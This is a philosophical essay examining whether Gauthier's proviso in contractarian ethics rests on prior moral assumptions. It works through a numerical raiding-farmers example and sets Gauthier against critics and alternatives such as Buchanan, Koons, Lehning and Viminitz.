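The former slaves can stop serving because the masters can no longer coerce them. If the masters had kept their whips and overseers, the slaves would have good reason to keep working. A could likewise go back to raiding if B stopped paying. Suppose she has disbanded her raiding party and would have to spend 5 units to raise another. Three years of raids, at a gain of 2 units a year, would bring her 6. If B knows this, he does better to keep paying, because paying leaves him with 3 units a year and being raided leaves him with 2. The threat ends only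 if A would have to spend more on a new raiding party than she expects to gain from it.

Gauthier could reply that B is then still giving in to force and not complying voluntarily. This is a good reply, because an arrangement that depends on force uses up resources. A has to keep her raiding party ready, and B has a reason to build defences so that he can stop handing anything over to A. Peace saves only the 2 units a year that the fighting used to destroy, so if the two farmers together use 2 units a year to stay prepared, they gain nothing from the agreement.

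So slavery can last, and so can freedom without service, but an agreement that combines freedom with service will not last. Masters who foresee this may keep their slaves. They have a self-interested reason to free them only if they would gain more from dealing with free people than they now do from slavery.

### Does paying invite coercion?

A started raiding because it gained her 2 units a year, not because she expected B to pay her to stop. B's willingness to pay makes raiding more attractive by raising her gain to 3, but she would keep raiding if he refused.

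It would stop some other people. Suppose Farmer C also grows 2 units but is a poor thief. If she raids B, the fighting destroys 2.5 units, leaving her with 1.5 and him with 4, so she would be foolish to raid for the grain alone. But if B is known to bargain from whatever position a raid leaves him in, the two will split the 2.5 units that peace would save, and C will have 2.75. Raiding then loses her half a unit in the first year but brings her an extra 0.75 every year afterwards. If B is known to refuse such bargains, C has no reason to raid, and B keeps his 6 units.

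The second step is therefore much stronger against the threat point than against Buchanan's natural distribution, because a policy of never giving in removes the reason to make threats but not the reason to carry out raids that benefit the raider anyway. B's best policy might be to pay A and refuse C, if he can tell them apart.

That policy would give C a reason to become a better thief. Koons (1994) makes an argument of this kind on Gauthier's behalf in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. If two people divide the gains from cooperation on terms that ignore predation, neither has a reason to prey on the other, and each gets 3. If the terms reward predation, someone who preys on a peaceful neighbour gets 4 and leaves the neighbour with 1, so both prey and each gets 2. Both would therefore prefer the terms that ignore predation.

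Koons thinks this argument fails because a society can work out how people would do in a fight without having them fight or prepare for one. He proposes imagining a state of nature in which people have their native strengths and weaknesses but none of the weapons or defences they have invested in. Nobody can improve her position in this imaginary fight by buying a sword, so nobody wastes anything on predation. If A is a naturally gifted thief who would still end up at (4, 2), she can claim the terms that follow from (4, 2) without stealing anything. Avoiding the waste of predation is therefore a reason to stop people from raiding and arming themselves, but not a reason to ignore who would win.

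### Refusing a bad bargain

B loses more by refusing when the two farmers could also work together. Bargaining from the raids would give them (9, 7), while bargaining from no interaction would give them (6, 10). If B refuses (9, 7) and they can't agree, the raids continue and B gets 2 units instead of 7.

Gauthier calls a person broadly compliant if she joins any arrangement that leaves her better off than no cooperation at all, and narrowly compliant if she joins only when her share is at least fair. Koons sets out the case for being narrowly compliant. If people were broadly compliant, others would gain by holding out for most of the benefits, and the broadly compliant would end up with very little. Others have no reason to make such demands of narrowly compliant people, who would refuse them.

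Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected in 1987 that this argument overlooks free-riding. If enough people refuse unfair terms, there will be fewer exploiters, which benefits everyone. But anyone who accepts unfair terms gets the same benefit and can also do business with the exploiters who remain. In one of Koons's illustrations, two people each get 2 if both refuse unfair terms and 1 if both accept them. If only one accepts, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

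Koons's solution is to shun the free-riders as well. He recommends cooperating only on fair terms, and only with people who have the same disposition. Peter Danielson had similarly proposed that people refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms. Koons thinks this doesn't go far enough, because some people will refuse unfair terms themselves but leave the shunning to others. With his stricter rule, the two people in the example get 3 each if both refuse and 2 each if both accept, and someone who accepts alone gets only 1. Refusing is now the best choice if the other person refuses, but accepting is still best if the other person accepts. Koons expects rational people to settle on refusing, since both prefer that result. But they have to refuse together, because B gains nothing by being the only farmer in the district who won't pay raiders.

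Koons points out that people could have this disposition with any conception of fairness, including one that measures gains relative to the outcome of a fight. The table shows what happens if each farmer will cooperate on only one set of terms, with A's grain listed first.

| | B holds to the no-interaction terms | B holds to the raiding terms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds to the no-interaction terms | (6, 10) | (4, 2) |
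| A holds to the raiding terms | (4, 2) | (9, 7) |

Once both have settled on the same terms, neither can gain by switching alone. B is rational to refuse the raiding terms if he expects A to give way, since she would rather have 6 than 4. But A is just as rational to insist on them if she expects B to give way, since he would rather have 7 than 2. A does better to hold to the raiding terms if she thinks there is more than a 2 in 7 chance that B will hold to them too. B needs more confidence than A, because he does better to hold to the no-interaction terms only if he thinks there is more than a 5 in 13 chance that A will do the same.

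Koons compares this to two people trying to meet in New York without having arranged a place. They will probably choose somewhere that stands out, such as Times Square at noon. Precedent often makes one conception of fairness stand out in a society, and Koons expects people to keep it however arbitrary it looks from outside. So in a district where farmers have always paid off raiders, a rational farmer might well keep paying.

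### Strength in numbers

A farmer who can't hold out alone may be able to hold out with others. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person and two weak but productive people. If bargaining starts from the outcome of a fight, the strong one gets 3 and the others get 1 each. But the two weaker people could together confine or kill her, and they would then have 2 each. They can therefore insist on bargaining from a peaceful starting point, which gives them 3 each and her 2. She has to agree, because she gets nothing if they exclude her.

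Koons does not think this justifies the proviso. In his view, it limits what people can claim but does not change the baseline. Nobody can expect terms that leave the others worse off than they would be cooperating without her. This limit is close to what Gauthier wanted, since he too compares people's situation with how they would do in someone's absence. But it protects the others only if they can combine against her and get rid of her, and B has nobody to combine with.

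Coalitions can also make things worse for the person left out. In another of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each. If two of them first commit to acting as a bloc, they get 3 each and the third person gets 1.5. The two take advantage of being able to manage without her better than she can manage without them, but they don't raid her or threaten to.

### What partners have to know

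Gauthier's constrained maximisers need some ability to recognise people who will cheat. To enforce the proviso, they also need to know how people acquired their goods. A's stored grain looks the same whether she grew it or stole it, and if she is honest from now on, a partner may find no sign of the theft in her present character. Refusing to bargain with people who hold stolen goods deters theft only if potential thieves expect others to find out.

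Even if everyone knows that A has raided B, C may have no self-interested reason to avoid A. C loses nothing from the raids and could gain by trading with A. Keeping away would make sense if C expected to be raided next, but not if she is well defended or has nothing worth stealing. Koons's rule would require her to give up profitable trade to help protect everybody else, which is rational only if enough other people follow the rule and would shun her for breaking it.

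Uzan-Milofsky argues that Gauthier doesn't fully explain how people would exclude cheats in practice. It is hard to keep one person off a road or stop her from steering by a lighthouse. If a society needs an elaborate system to do this, it has replaced Hobbes's system of enforcement with another one, and running it may use up much of what people gain by cooperating. Uzan-Milofsky also doubts that people can always cooperate with some while protecting themselves against others. In her example, athletes agree not to take steroids, and an athlete who suspects one rival of cheating can't take them against that rival alone. Farmers who arm themselves have a similar difficulty, because the guards a farmer hires to deal with one neighbour may also alarm the peaceful ones.

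### A bargain that nobody made

So far, the farmers have been deciding whether to keep an agreement they actually made, but Gauthier's bargain is hypothetical. He said in 1979 that we may assess the ways we cooperate as if they were the outcome of a bargain, whether or not anyone ever bargained over them.

A self-interested person has a reason to keep the agreements she has made if nobody will make any more with her otherwise. It is less clear why she should keep an agreement she never made but would have made in other circumstances. Last spring, before he knew how the weather would turn out, B would have promised a third of a good harvest to anyone who promised to help him after a bad one. Nobody made him the offer. Now that the harvest is good, it isn't irrational for him to keep all of it. People would have made many agreements if circumstances had been different, and most of them have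 no bearing on what it is rational to do now. Gauthier needs to explain why the bargain that starts from the proviso is different.

In 2013, Gauthier answered that people can't actually hold the bargaining session, but following the principles they would have agreed on there brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. This may appeal to people who already want to live in such a society. But Gauthier set out to persuade someone who might not want to, and he doesn't tell her what she would gain. She could reasonably ask whether her actual neighbours will refuse to deal with her unless she follows those principles. If they will, she has a reason to follow them, but it comes from her neighbours' expectations, and she would have just as strong a reason to follow different principles if they expected those instead.

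In *Rationality in Agreement*, Harman (1988) contrasts Gauthier's theory with his own, in which the moral principles that apply to a person come from conventions she has implicitly accepted in her dealings with others. He takes Gauthier to hold that certain basic principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement. A convention that people actually follow already influences what they do, which a hypothetical bargain does not. But the convention may have grown out of conquest or theft, and then following it would preserve the advantages that Gauthier wanted to remove.

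### Equals and unequals

A stronger party has a self-interested reason to accept the proviso only if peaceful cooperation on its terms is worth more to her than predation. Farmer A gets 6 units if she bargains from the no-interaction baseline and 4 if she raids, so she gains by giving up raiding. But if she could take 5 of B's 6 units every year without losses, she would have 7, and the fair agreement would leave her worse off. B could refuse to work with her on any other terms, but that would not stop her from taking his grain.

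In 1979, Gauthier discussed David Hume's example of rational creatures too weak to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought that justice would not bind us in dealing with them. The Greens are in this position with respect to the Purples, who don't need their cooperation and have nothing to fear if they refuse it. Torek notes that in Gauthier's theory it is rational to accept the proviso only so far as one expects to benefit from cooperating with others. The argument from keeping bargains therefore gives the Purples no reason to spare the Greens, whether or not the proviso itself protects them.

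The argument also covers less than the proviso does among people who are roughly equal. The upstream fisher would dump his waste whether or not anyone downstream was willing to trade with him, so buying his fish without demanding compensation doesn't encourage him to pollute. The people downstream may be able to get compensation by bargaining hard, but Gauthier's proviso requires him to compensate them as soon as they begin to trade.

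Self-interest supports a limit on predation, most strongly among near equals who expect to deal with each other for a long time and can find out how their partners have behaved. Such people have good reason not to reward a threat if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, and good reason to agree that nobody should raid or arm for raiding. But they could accept all of this and still divide the harvest according to who would have won a fight. To reach the no-interaction baseline, B must give A a reason to disregard her advantage as a thief even when she has never used it, and the argument about which bargains people keep does not provide one.

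## Is the proviso a moral principle assumed in advance?

Even if someone could give A such a reason, and rational people would accept some limit on predation before they bargain, they would still have to choose which limit. They could rule out threats but let people keep what they gained from raids, rule out raids as well, or start everyone from equal positions. Gauthier's proviso rules out both threats and raids, but it also depends on what he compares people's situations with, whom he takes to own natural talents, and whom he counts as a party to the bargain. His critics argue that he could have settled these matters only on moral grounds.

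### Both sides of the dilemma

Without any limit, people do better in the bargain if they can do more damage outside it. Rawls called the resulting rule "to each according to his threat advantage" and denied that it was a principle of justice. Under mutual threats, Farmer A gets 10 of the 16 units, although she is less productive than B. A theory that accepts this outcome may describe power accurately, but it gives B no reason to regard the terms as moral.

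The proviso reduces the role of the agreement. Contractarians want moral norms to come from agreement, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, it is unclear what the agreement contributes if people need a moral norm before they can reach it. In Gauthier's theory, the farmers have duties to each other before they bargain. A may not raid B, injure him or force him to work for her, and she must compensate him for the costs she imposes on him. These rules make up much of what people ordinarily mean by morality, but the farmers bargain only over the 8 units that cooperation adds. Lehning goes further and describes everything that follows in the theory as a specification of the proviso and the initial position.

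Lehning thinks the project would be stronger if people first agreed on their rights and then bargained over the surplus. But the agreement on rights would need a disagreement point too. If that point is what people would have without any rights, the farmers start from Buchanan's raids again. If people choose their rights without knowing whether they will be A or B, they are behind Rawls's veil of ignorance again. At some stage, a contractarian has to use a starting point that nobody agreed to.

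That starting point need not be a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two non-moral defenses of it. The starting point could follow from what it means to be rational, or self-interested people could have strategic reasons to accept it. Gauthier's argument about which bargains people keep is of the second kind, and it supports a ban on raiding better than it supports the rest of the proviso.

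### Why compare people with their situation alone?

Whether B has made A worse off depends on what we compare her situation with. Gauthier compares it with what she would have if B were absent, which is 2 units, and the bargain then gives (6, 10). Suppose instead that people in this valley expect anyone with a good harvest to give 1 unit to a neighbour with a poor one. If B keeps everything, A has less than she had reason to expect, and she could say that he has worsened her situation. That expectation sets the baseline at (3, 5), and the bargain gives (7, 9). If we compare her situation with an equal share of what the two grow separately, the baseline is (4, 4) and the bargain gives (8, 8).

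All three baselines rule out raiding, so an argument against raiding cannot choose between them.

Gauthier offers a separate argument for comparing people's situation with how they would fare alone. Lehning quotes him as saying that each human being has preferences and capacities which, in the absence of others, she naturally uses to get what she wants. Gauthier calls this basis "in no way arbitrary" and thinks that a principle which ignored it would not treat human beings as actors. This argument has some force against equal shares, which take no account of what each farmer can do. It has much less force against the custom of giving a unit to a poorer neighbour, which takes account of the 6 units B can grow by himself but requires him to give up one of them.

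It is also hard to say what people could do alone. It is easy to estimate how much grain A would grow without B, but an orchestral violinist has no comparable output to measure without everybody else. Lehning, defending Rawls, argues that talents are effective only in social cooperation. He points out that Gauthier himself writes elsewhere that cooperation lets people use their powers for ends beyond their individual capacities.

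Gauthier could reply that absence is the only one of the three comparisons that doesn't require a moral judgement first. What A would grow without B is a matter of fact, while equal shares and neighbourly help both seem to involve a view about what B owes her. I think this is the best argument for his choice, but it isn't enough. The raiding outcome of (4, 2) is also a matter of fact, and Gauthier refuses to start from it. So he needs a reason to use one fact as the baseline and not the other. His reason is that a principle must treat people's natural capacities as "normatively fundamental", which is a claim about what ought to count.

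### Who owns a talent?

So far, B has grown more than A because he has better land. Lehning contrasts Nozick with the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Both think people own themselves, but Nozick thinks they can acquire strong rights to unequal amounts of land and other resources, while Steiner wants to share out natural resources equally. On a view like Steiner's, B's better land gives him no claim to start the bargaining ahead of A.

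Suppose the farmers have equally good land, but B is better at farming. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Gauthier objects that it lets the less talented take advantage of the more talented. If a principle like this moved the farmers from (6, 10) to (8, 8), he would say that A was taking advantage of B. But if B's skill were a common asset, B would be taking advantage of A at (6, 10) by keeping more than his share of what it produces. Gauthier attributes this common-asset view to Rawls. Lehning replies that Rawls instead thought people have a right to their natural abilities and to whatever they become entitled to by taking part in a fair social process, so neither the more talented nor the less talented take advantage of the other.

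Whoever is right about Rawls, a ban on taking advantage cannot settle who should benefit from B's skill, because we have to know what each farmer is entitled to before we can tell who is taking advantage of whom. This is one reason Lehning complains that Gauthier conflates morality, impartiality, justice and not taking advantage.

Gauthier derives people's ownership of their talents by comparing how each person fares in an interaction with how they would fare if the other person were absent, but choosing this comparison already requires a moral judgement.

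It also leaves him treating different talents differently. A may be as gifted at stealing as B is at farming, but only B's gift improves his initial position. The proviso explains why, since A needs a victim and B does not. It doesn't explain how Gauthier treats a talent for haggling. If A bargains well enough to get 9 of the 16 units, B still has 7, which is more than he would have without her, so she hasn't violated the proviso. Gauthier instead excludes her advantage by having an "ideally rational self" represent each person at the bargaining table, so that nobody bargains better than anyone else. Lehning finds it strange that people bring unequal mental and physical capacities to the table but equal bargaining skill, and he calls this an ad hoc way of saving procedural equality. Gauthier's approach has some merit, because a theory of rational choice has to assume something about how well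 people reason, and perfect reasoning is the usual assumption. Still, the theory then doesn't start from people exactly as they are.

Gunnarsson (2000), in *From here to pre-social agreement*, raises the objection from the standpoint of self-interest. Gauthier argues that if people in existing societies who maximise their own utility and want nobody to be coerced kept renegotiating their terms, they would arrive at the terms that people in his initial situation would choose. Gunnarsson imagines a "pure utility maximizer" who denies this. The proviso lets naturally better endowed people improve their bargaining position as long as they don't do it at others' expense. The maximizer objects that Gauthier simply grants them this advantage, when it should itself have to pass the test of utility maximisation.

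This doesn't show that a fair baseline would ignore talent. The pure utility maximiser might be hoping for equal shares, or to profit from being a good thief. But Gauthier promised a starting point she could accept whatever she hopes for, and she can reasonably ask what she gets in return for respecting B's talent.

### The other end of the formula

Unequal talents affect the bargain through the baseline and through the best outcome each person could claim, since Gauthier's rule depends on both. In *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (1982), the philosopher David Braybrooke asked whether the fixed social inequalities behind these best outcomes were acceptable.

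Suppose N and M would both have nothing without cooperation. N has a talent that their society values, so the arrangement best for him would give him 20 units of income and M none. The arrangement best for M would give her only 10 and N none, and every mixture of the two is possible. Gauthier's rule gives each of them half of what they could claim, so N gets 10 and M gets 5. N ends up with twice as much as M, even though they started equal and neither threatened the other.

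Some of N's advantage may have little to do with how much other people need him. In a note, Braybrooke says society could get almost as much amusement from basketball played by people five and a half feet tall as from watching Wilt Chamberlain score. He also quotes the seventeenth-century clergyman Jeremy Taylor, who thought that a man who excels because of a healthier body deserves no more praise for it than for being born in Italy.

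In *Justified Inequality?*, Gauthier (1982) replied that only a contractarian theory is compatible with the theory of rational choice. He assumed that people are paid according to what their work adds to production. But he conceded in a note that they receive exactly the fruits of their own labour only if there is no factor rent. Factor rent is the income a scarce resource earns beyond the amount needed to bring it into use. If a basketball player would play for 2 units and earns 20, the other 18 are rent. Gauthier set this complication aside, although it matters a great deal for people with rare talents.

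In *Inequalities Not Conceded Yet*, Braybrooke (1982) admitted that he had criticized earlier stages of Gauthier's thinking, but maintained that no single principle is uniquely attractive to people entering a social contract, and that it is hard to persuade people to respect others' maximum claims when they lose by doing so. The proviso constrains where people start, so it does not answer an objection about the most they could get. M might accept that N owns his talent and still ask why the highest income that some society could pay him should affect her share.

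### Does rationality require equal treatment?

Even the equal split of the surplus may involve more than rationality. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both include the symmetry condition, that parties in identical positions get the same. In 2014, the philosopher John Thrasher argued that contractarians are not entitled to assume this condition, because it is a substantive constraint on the outcome that does not follow from the parties' rationality. He thinks relying on it undermines the aim of deriving justice from a rational bargain.

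A simple game shows why someone might agree with him. The two farmers each write down how much of the 8-unit surplus they want. If the demands add up to 8 or less, each gets what they asked for; otherwise neither gets any of it. If A expects B to demand 7, her best demand is 1, and if B expects her to demand 1, his best demand is 7. Neither then has a reason to change, and the final division is (3, 13). Neither would have a reason to change from demands of 4 and 4, or of 6 and 2, either. The farmers are equally rational in every case, and what they demand depends on what they expect from each other.

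In 2015, Johanna Thoma argued that symmetry can be derived without moral assumptions if we are clear about what contractarians are asking. They are asking what rational people would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise their society, not what those people would do in a game with fixed rules. In a real negotiation, one party may have an advantage because he makes the first or last offer. But if the parties also have to agree on how to negotiate, neither party need accept a procedure that favours the other. Thoma acknowledged that she had described what people's expectations must be like when they reach agreement, but had not shown that those expectations could settle on only one division.

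I don't think the baseline problem depends on who is right here. If Thrasher is right, Gauthier needs a further assumption to get from (2, 6) to (6, 10). If Thoma is right, Gauthier can have the equal split, but he could have it from any baseline. Splitting the surplus equally after a raid is also symmetrical, and it gives (9, 7).

### Who is at the table?

Gauthier's theory also needs an account of who takes part in the bargain. People have a self-interested reason to include someone only if they gain by it. Suppose A has a severely disabled sister who can grow nothing by herself and adds nothing to the joint harvest. If she took part as an equal, each of the three would get about 2.67 of the 8 surplus units, so A and B would each get about 1.33 units less than they would without her. Neither has a self-interested reason to accept this, and the sister has no threat that would change their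 minds.

The proviso does not help her either, because people have reason to respect it only when dealing with those they expect to cooperate with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractarian theories risk excluding severely disabled people, the global poor and animals from the scope of justice, and that some critics, including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, find this completely unacceptable.

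Kittay also points out that a contract will tend to underestimate the needs of carers. Suppose A gives her sister 1 unit a year whether or not she cooperates with B. Without an agreement, A has 1 unit left for herself and B has 6. With one, they have 15 units to divide after the sister gets hers, and an equal split of the surplus gives A 5 and B 10. B would also get 10 if A had no sister to support, so the sister's unit comes entirely out of A's share.

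Some contractarians think they can include more people than this suggests. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that most disabled people can contribute, or could do so with the right accommodation, so everybody gains by including them. For those who cannot, he proposed a social insurance scheme that would guarantee a dignified standard of care. But people who know they are healthy would not want to pay the same premiums as people who already need care. Suppose care costs 100 units, 5 people in a group of 100 already need it, and each of the other 95 has a 1 per cent chance of needing it. An equal premium would be about 6 units, but the 95 could insure themselves for 1 unit each if they left the other 5 out. They would agree to the equal premium only if they did not know which group they were in, and Gauthier's bargainers know which group they belong to.

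Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest instead that cooperation depends on trust, and that disabled people who rely on others contribute to it by trusting their carers despite the risk of neglect. This would benefit everyone, since agreements are easier to enforce where people trust one another. But the trust that any one person adds may be small compared with the cost of her care, and a purely self-interested bargainer would compare the two.

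Animals are harder to include because they cannot bargain at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an indirect way to include them. Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she recognises the moral standing of his dog, Rosko, and Jane then has duties to Rosko as well as to Bob. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, holds that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, suggest. He thinks it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment, while allowing some beings to have more standing than others. But if animals are protected in the way Rosko is, their protection depends on somebody caring about them, and a stray that nobody likes has none. Gauthier also could not use Bob's affection for Rosko without giving up the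 assumption that bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, or at least explaining why they may care about dogs but not about people.

Gauthier's premises leave out A's sister without any moral judgement, and he would need one to include her. This makes it harder for him to defend the baseline on the grounds that most people would recognise its results as fair. If he may appeal to what seems fair when choosing the baseline, his critics may do the same about who takes part.

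### Moral content, circularity and moral justification

Gauthier accepts that the proviso is part of morality. Lehning quotes passages in which Gauthier says that it gives people rights and that an impartial chooser would adopt it. His best reply to his critics is that he doesn't assume it, because people who want to cooperate have reason to accept it as a condition of doing so, whether or not they care about morality. They have this reason before they bargain over the surplus. The proviso would then be a moral principle with a rational justification, which is what he set out to find.

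This is a good answer to the charge that the proviso has moral content. Anyone who derives morality from non-moral premises has to arrive at a moral principle somewhere, and it makes no difference whether that happens before the bargain or in it. Gauthier can admit that much of his morality does not come from agreement. Pointing out that the proviso forbids theft does not show a flaw in the argument for it.

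A different charge is that the theory is circular. It would be if Gauthier used the bargain to justify the proviso and the proviso to justify the bargain. His argument about compliance need not do this, because it starts from what people gain by keeping or breaking agreements. It becomes circular only if he says that rational people keep fair bargains and then defines a fair bargain as one that starts from the proviso. He can avoid this by leaving open what people regard as fair, but then the argument would support any terms that enough people insisted on.

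The charge has more force against Gauthier's other argument, about the chooser who does not know which member of society she is. Gauthier says that she must choose rules under which interaction is mutually beneficial, and will therefore choose the proviso. But Lehning points out that Gauthier has already defined benefit and harm by comparison with the other person's absence. A chooser with an equal chance of being A or B can expect 8 units from (6, 10), from (7, 9) and from (8, 8), so her own interests give her no reason to prefer the first. She arrives at the proviso because the description of her choice includes the comparison with absence. Lehning concludes that both of Gauthier's arguments beg the question. I think he is right about this one but too harsh on the compliance argument.

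The remaining charge is that the proviso needs a moral justification. Gauthier could try to answer it by building more into the idea of rationality. In 2013, he stopped describing the parties as bargainers who maximise their own utility and instead described them as rational cooperators, who look for outcomes that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off. They choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain from cooperation is as large as possible. But to calculate that gain, they still need a baseline, which is what each person would have without any of the benefits of cooperation. There is also a limit to how much Gauthier can build into rationality. Michael Moehler has argued that constrained maximisation already moralises practical reasoning and so departs from traditional contractarianism. Someone with no moral motives could accept that cooperators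 reason as Gauthier describes and still ask why she should reason like them.

This charge holds against part of the proviso. Self-interest can support some limit on predation, but it doesn't require people to measure harm by comparison with the other person's absence, or to let a talent for farming, but not a talent for theft, improve someone's starting point. Those parts depend on a moral view about what people owe one another or are entitled to. Many people would accept that view, and B certainly would because it gives him 10 of the 16 units. But Gauthier was trying to convince someone who started with no moral views.

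## Can a contractarian do without the proviso?

A theory meant to convince someone with no moral views could leave the proviso out and start from whatever people manage to hold without any rules. The resulting bargain would favor people who are good at fighting, but the theory would not assume morality in advance. Buchanan (1975) built a theory of this kind in *The Limits of Liberty* to explain how law and property could arise among people who are unequal and think only of themselves.

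### Starting from a fight

In Buchanan's theory, people start with no property, not even in things they have made. *Constitutional Contract*, the chapter that sets out the theory, describes each person only by her preferences, her abilities and her surroundings. Two people on separate islands need no rights, because neither can affect the other. On a shared island, each can produce goods or take the other's, and each may have to spend effort hiding and guarding what she has.

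First suppose that they leave each other alone. One does 6 units of work to get 10 units of bananas, and the other does 5 to get 12. Buchanan calls this an arbitrary place to start, because neither has a reason to stay there. If one leaves her store unguarded, the other gains by raiding it. They settle only at the natural distribution, the balance of attack and defence that Gauthier rejected as a baseline.

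Buchanan argues that people have no basis for negotiating until they reach this point, because before then somebody could still improve her position by fighting harder and would have no reason to accept terms that reflected how things stood. Nor can anyone appeal to existing rights, since Buchanan rejected natural rights and held that rights come into existence only when people agree to recognise them, as Meadowcroft (2023) explains in *Exchanges with and without the sword*. He also refused to assume that people start as equals, since a theory that depends on their equality fails if they turn out to be unequal. He claimed only to have relied less on normative influences than theorists who presume equality, not to have escaped them entirely.

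The first agreement is to disarm. Each person gives up some attack and defence in return for the others doing the same, which leaves everyone more effort for producing things. No one has to accept that the others are entitled to what they hold. Locke's idea that people own what they produce has no special standing at this stage. Buchanan thinks people might well settle on it if it left them all better off than fighting did, because it is simple and easy to understand. But anyone who lives better by raiding than by her own work would reject it.

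Farmer A is in that position. She grows 2 units alone and gets 4 by raiding, so she won't accept a rule that each farmer keeps only what they grow. If the two also agree to farm together, they bargain from (4, 2) and reach (9, 7). The theory explains this result without any moral premise. But if B thinks 7 units is too little, his only complaint under the theory is that he might do better if he were stronger.

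Where one party is much stronger, the disarmament pact may amount to slavery. The weak agree to work for the strong and keep slightly more than they could have kept by fighting. Buchanan included this case to make his theory fully general. Roger Congleton, who had written with Buchanan, remarked that if slavery is compatible with the theory, it is hard to see how any society could count as illegitimate. The political theorist Carole Pateman thought the theory justified the subjugation of the weak. Meadowcroft replies that Buchanan wanted to explain how such institutions arise, and did not claim that an agreement made them legitimate. That is a fair defence of Buchanan, but Gauthier can't use it, because he wanted the bargain to justify its terms to everyone who has to live by them.

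### When power shifts

A bargain that starts from the likely result of a fight may also need reopening when that result changes. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the book's next chapter, Buchanan imagines two people who would get 10 and 2 units without any rules. They disarm and get 15 and 7, a gain of 5 each. Years later, the richer one comes to think that a new fight would leave them with 6 each. He may then accept 13 and 9, because he would rather give up 2 units than risk the whole arrangement. An equal split of the gains over 6 each would give them 11 each, so the poorer one still has some reason to press for more.

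In a large society, much depends on whether the state will keep enforcing the old terms. Buchanan thinks people are more likely to obey rules voluntarily if they could not expect to do much better in a new negotiation. Children who inherit an agreement may feel less bound by it than the parents who made it. In his illustration, violations rise from 0.001 per cent of all behaviour to 0.01 per cent in a generation, with no change in enforcement. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. Buchanan expects people who own a lot of land or capital to support renegotiation more than people who live by their skills, because skills, unlike title deeds, would often still be worth something in a fight. He suggests this partly explains why the heirs of rich families often seem so interested in justice.

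The farmers would have the same trouble. Suppose B builds a wall, so that a raid would now leave each of them with 3 units. Bargaining from (3, 3) gives (8, 8), so B gains a unit by building the wall. A can win the unit back by buying ladders. Both therefore have a reason to keep preparing for a fight that neither expects, and these preparations use up some of what they gained by disarming.

Buchanan takes the existing rules as the starting point for any reform, whatever their history. "We start from here," he writes, adding that this is no defence of how things are. But he also wanted everyone whose rights a reform would change to consent to it, which in practice means compensating the losers. Meadowcroft argues that, on this view, abolishing slavery would have required the slave owners' consent. Suppose A owns B and has 9 units a year after paying for guards, while B has 1. If she freed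 him, they could produce 16 units together, and splitting the extra 6 equally would give her 12 and him 4. B would be free, but he would have less than the 6 units he could grow if he had never met her.

Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit to Buchanan's theory, so that people may leave arrangements they find intolerable. He thinks this would separate real consent from agreements made under duress and maintained by force. The right's value to B depends on what he may take with him. If he leaves with his land and crop, he has 6 units to fall back on, as he would under Gauthier's proviso. If he leaves with nothing, he may have to go back to A and accept whatever she offers. So the right of exit needs a rule about property, and the same dispute arises over where that rule comes from.

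### If the talks fail

The philosopher Paul Viminitz argued in 2016 that Gauthier makes the wrong comparison. In his view, contractarians should ask what would happen if the parties failed to agree, not what would have happened if they had never met. This fits the choice a self-interested bargainer faces, because the other party will still be there if she refuses an agreement.

The two comparisons can differ even when nobody attacks anybody. Suppose two herders share a pasture. Each would get 5 units from it if the other did not exist. Without an agreement, they put out too many animals, the grass fails, and they get 2 units each. If they agree to limit their herds, they get 4 each. Compared with having the pasture alone, the agreement leaves each herder 1 unit worse off. The no-interaction baseline of (5, 5) adds up to more than the 8 units the pasture can yield when they share it, so there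 is no cooperative surplus. Compared with failing to agree, each gains 2 units, so it would be irrational to refuse the agreement.

This is a good reason not to use absence as the disagreement point in every case. It is a weaker objection to the proviso, which uses absence to decide which earlier gains people may keep. Neither herder profits from the other's presence, so neither has taken advantage of the other by grazing. Gauthier could therefore let them bargain from (2, 2) as well. He and Viminitz disagree only when one party gains at the other's expense.

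What the two farmers get if they fail to agree depends on whether they would then go home, raid or carry out threats. Viminitz's comparison correctly identifies what each would lose by refusing, and so which terms each can be expected to accept. But under this comparison, A's share rises from 6 units to 9 if she is known to be a raider, or to 10 if her threats are believable. A contractarian could exclude these outcomes by considering only what would happen if talks failed and everyone stayed peaceful, but that would require the kind of constraint the comparison was supposed to replace.

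### Making the proviso the first agreement

Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, keeps the proviso but makes it the first thing people agree on, rather than a condition they must meet before they can agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he treats agreement as a way of finding out what people have reason to do, not as an act that binds them. He therefore doesn't have to show that anyone ever signed such a contract.

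Like the agreement on rights that Lehning suggested, this one needs its own disagreement point. If the farmers would otherwise fight, they start from (4, 2), and a ban on raiding would move them to (2, 6). A would lose 2 units, so she would refuse the ban if nothing else came with it. She might accept it if it were a condition of farming together afterwards, since the two agreements combined would raise her from 4 to 6.

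A could reasonably object that B gets most of the benefit, since moving from (4, 2) to (6, 10) gives her 2 more units and him 8 more. Gauthier's own rule, minimax relative concession, supports her complaint. Starting from the fight, the most A could get is 14, because B would refuse anything below 2. At (6, 10) her relative concession is (14 − 6)/(14 − 4), or 0.8. The most B could get is 12, so his concession is (12 − 10)/(12 − 2), or 0.2. At (9, 7), each concedes 0.5. People who applied the rule to the whole deal would therefore choose (9, 7) rather than the terms the proviso leads to.

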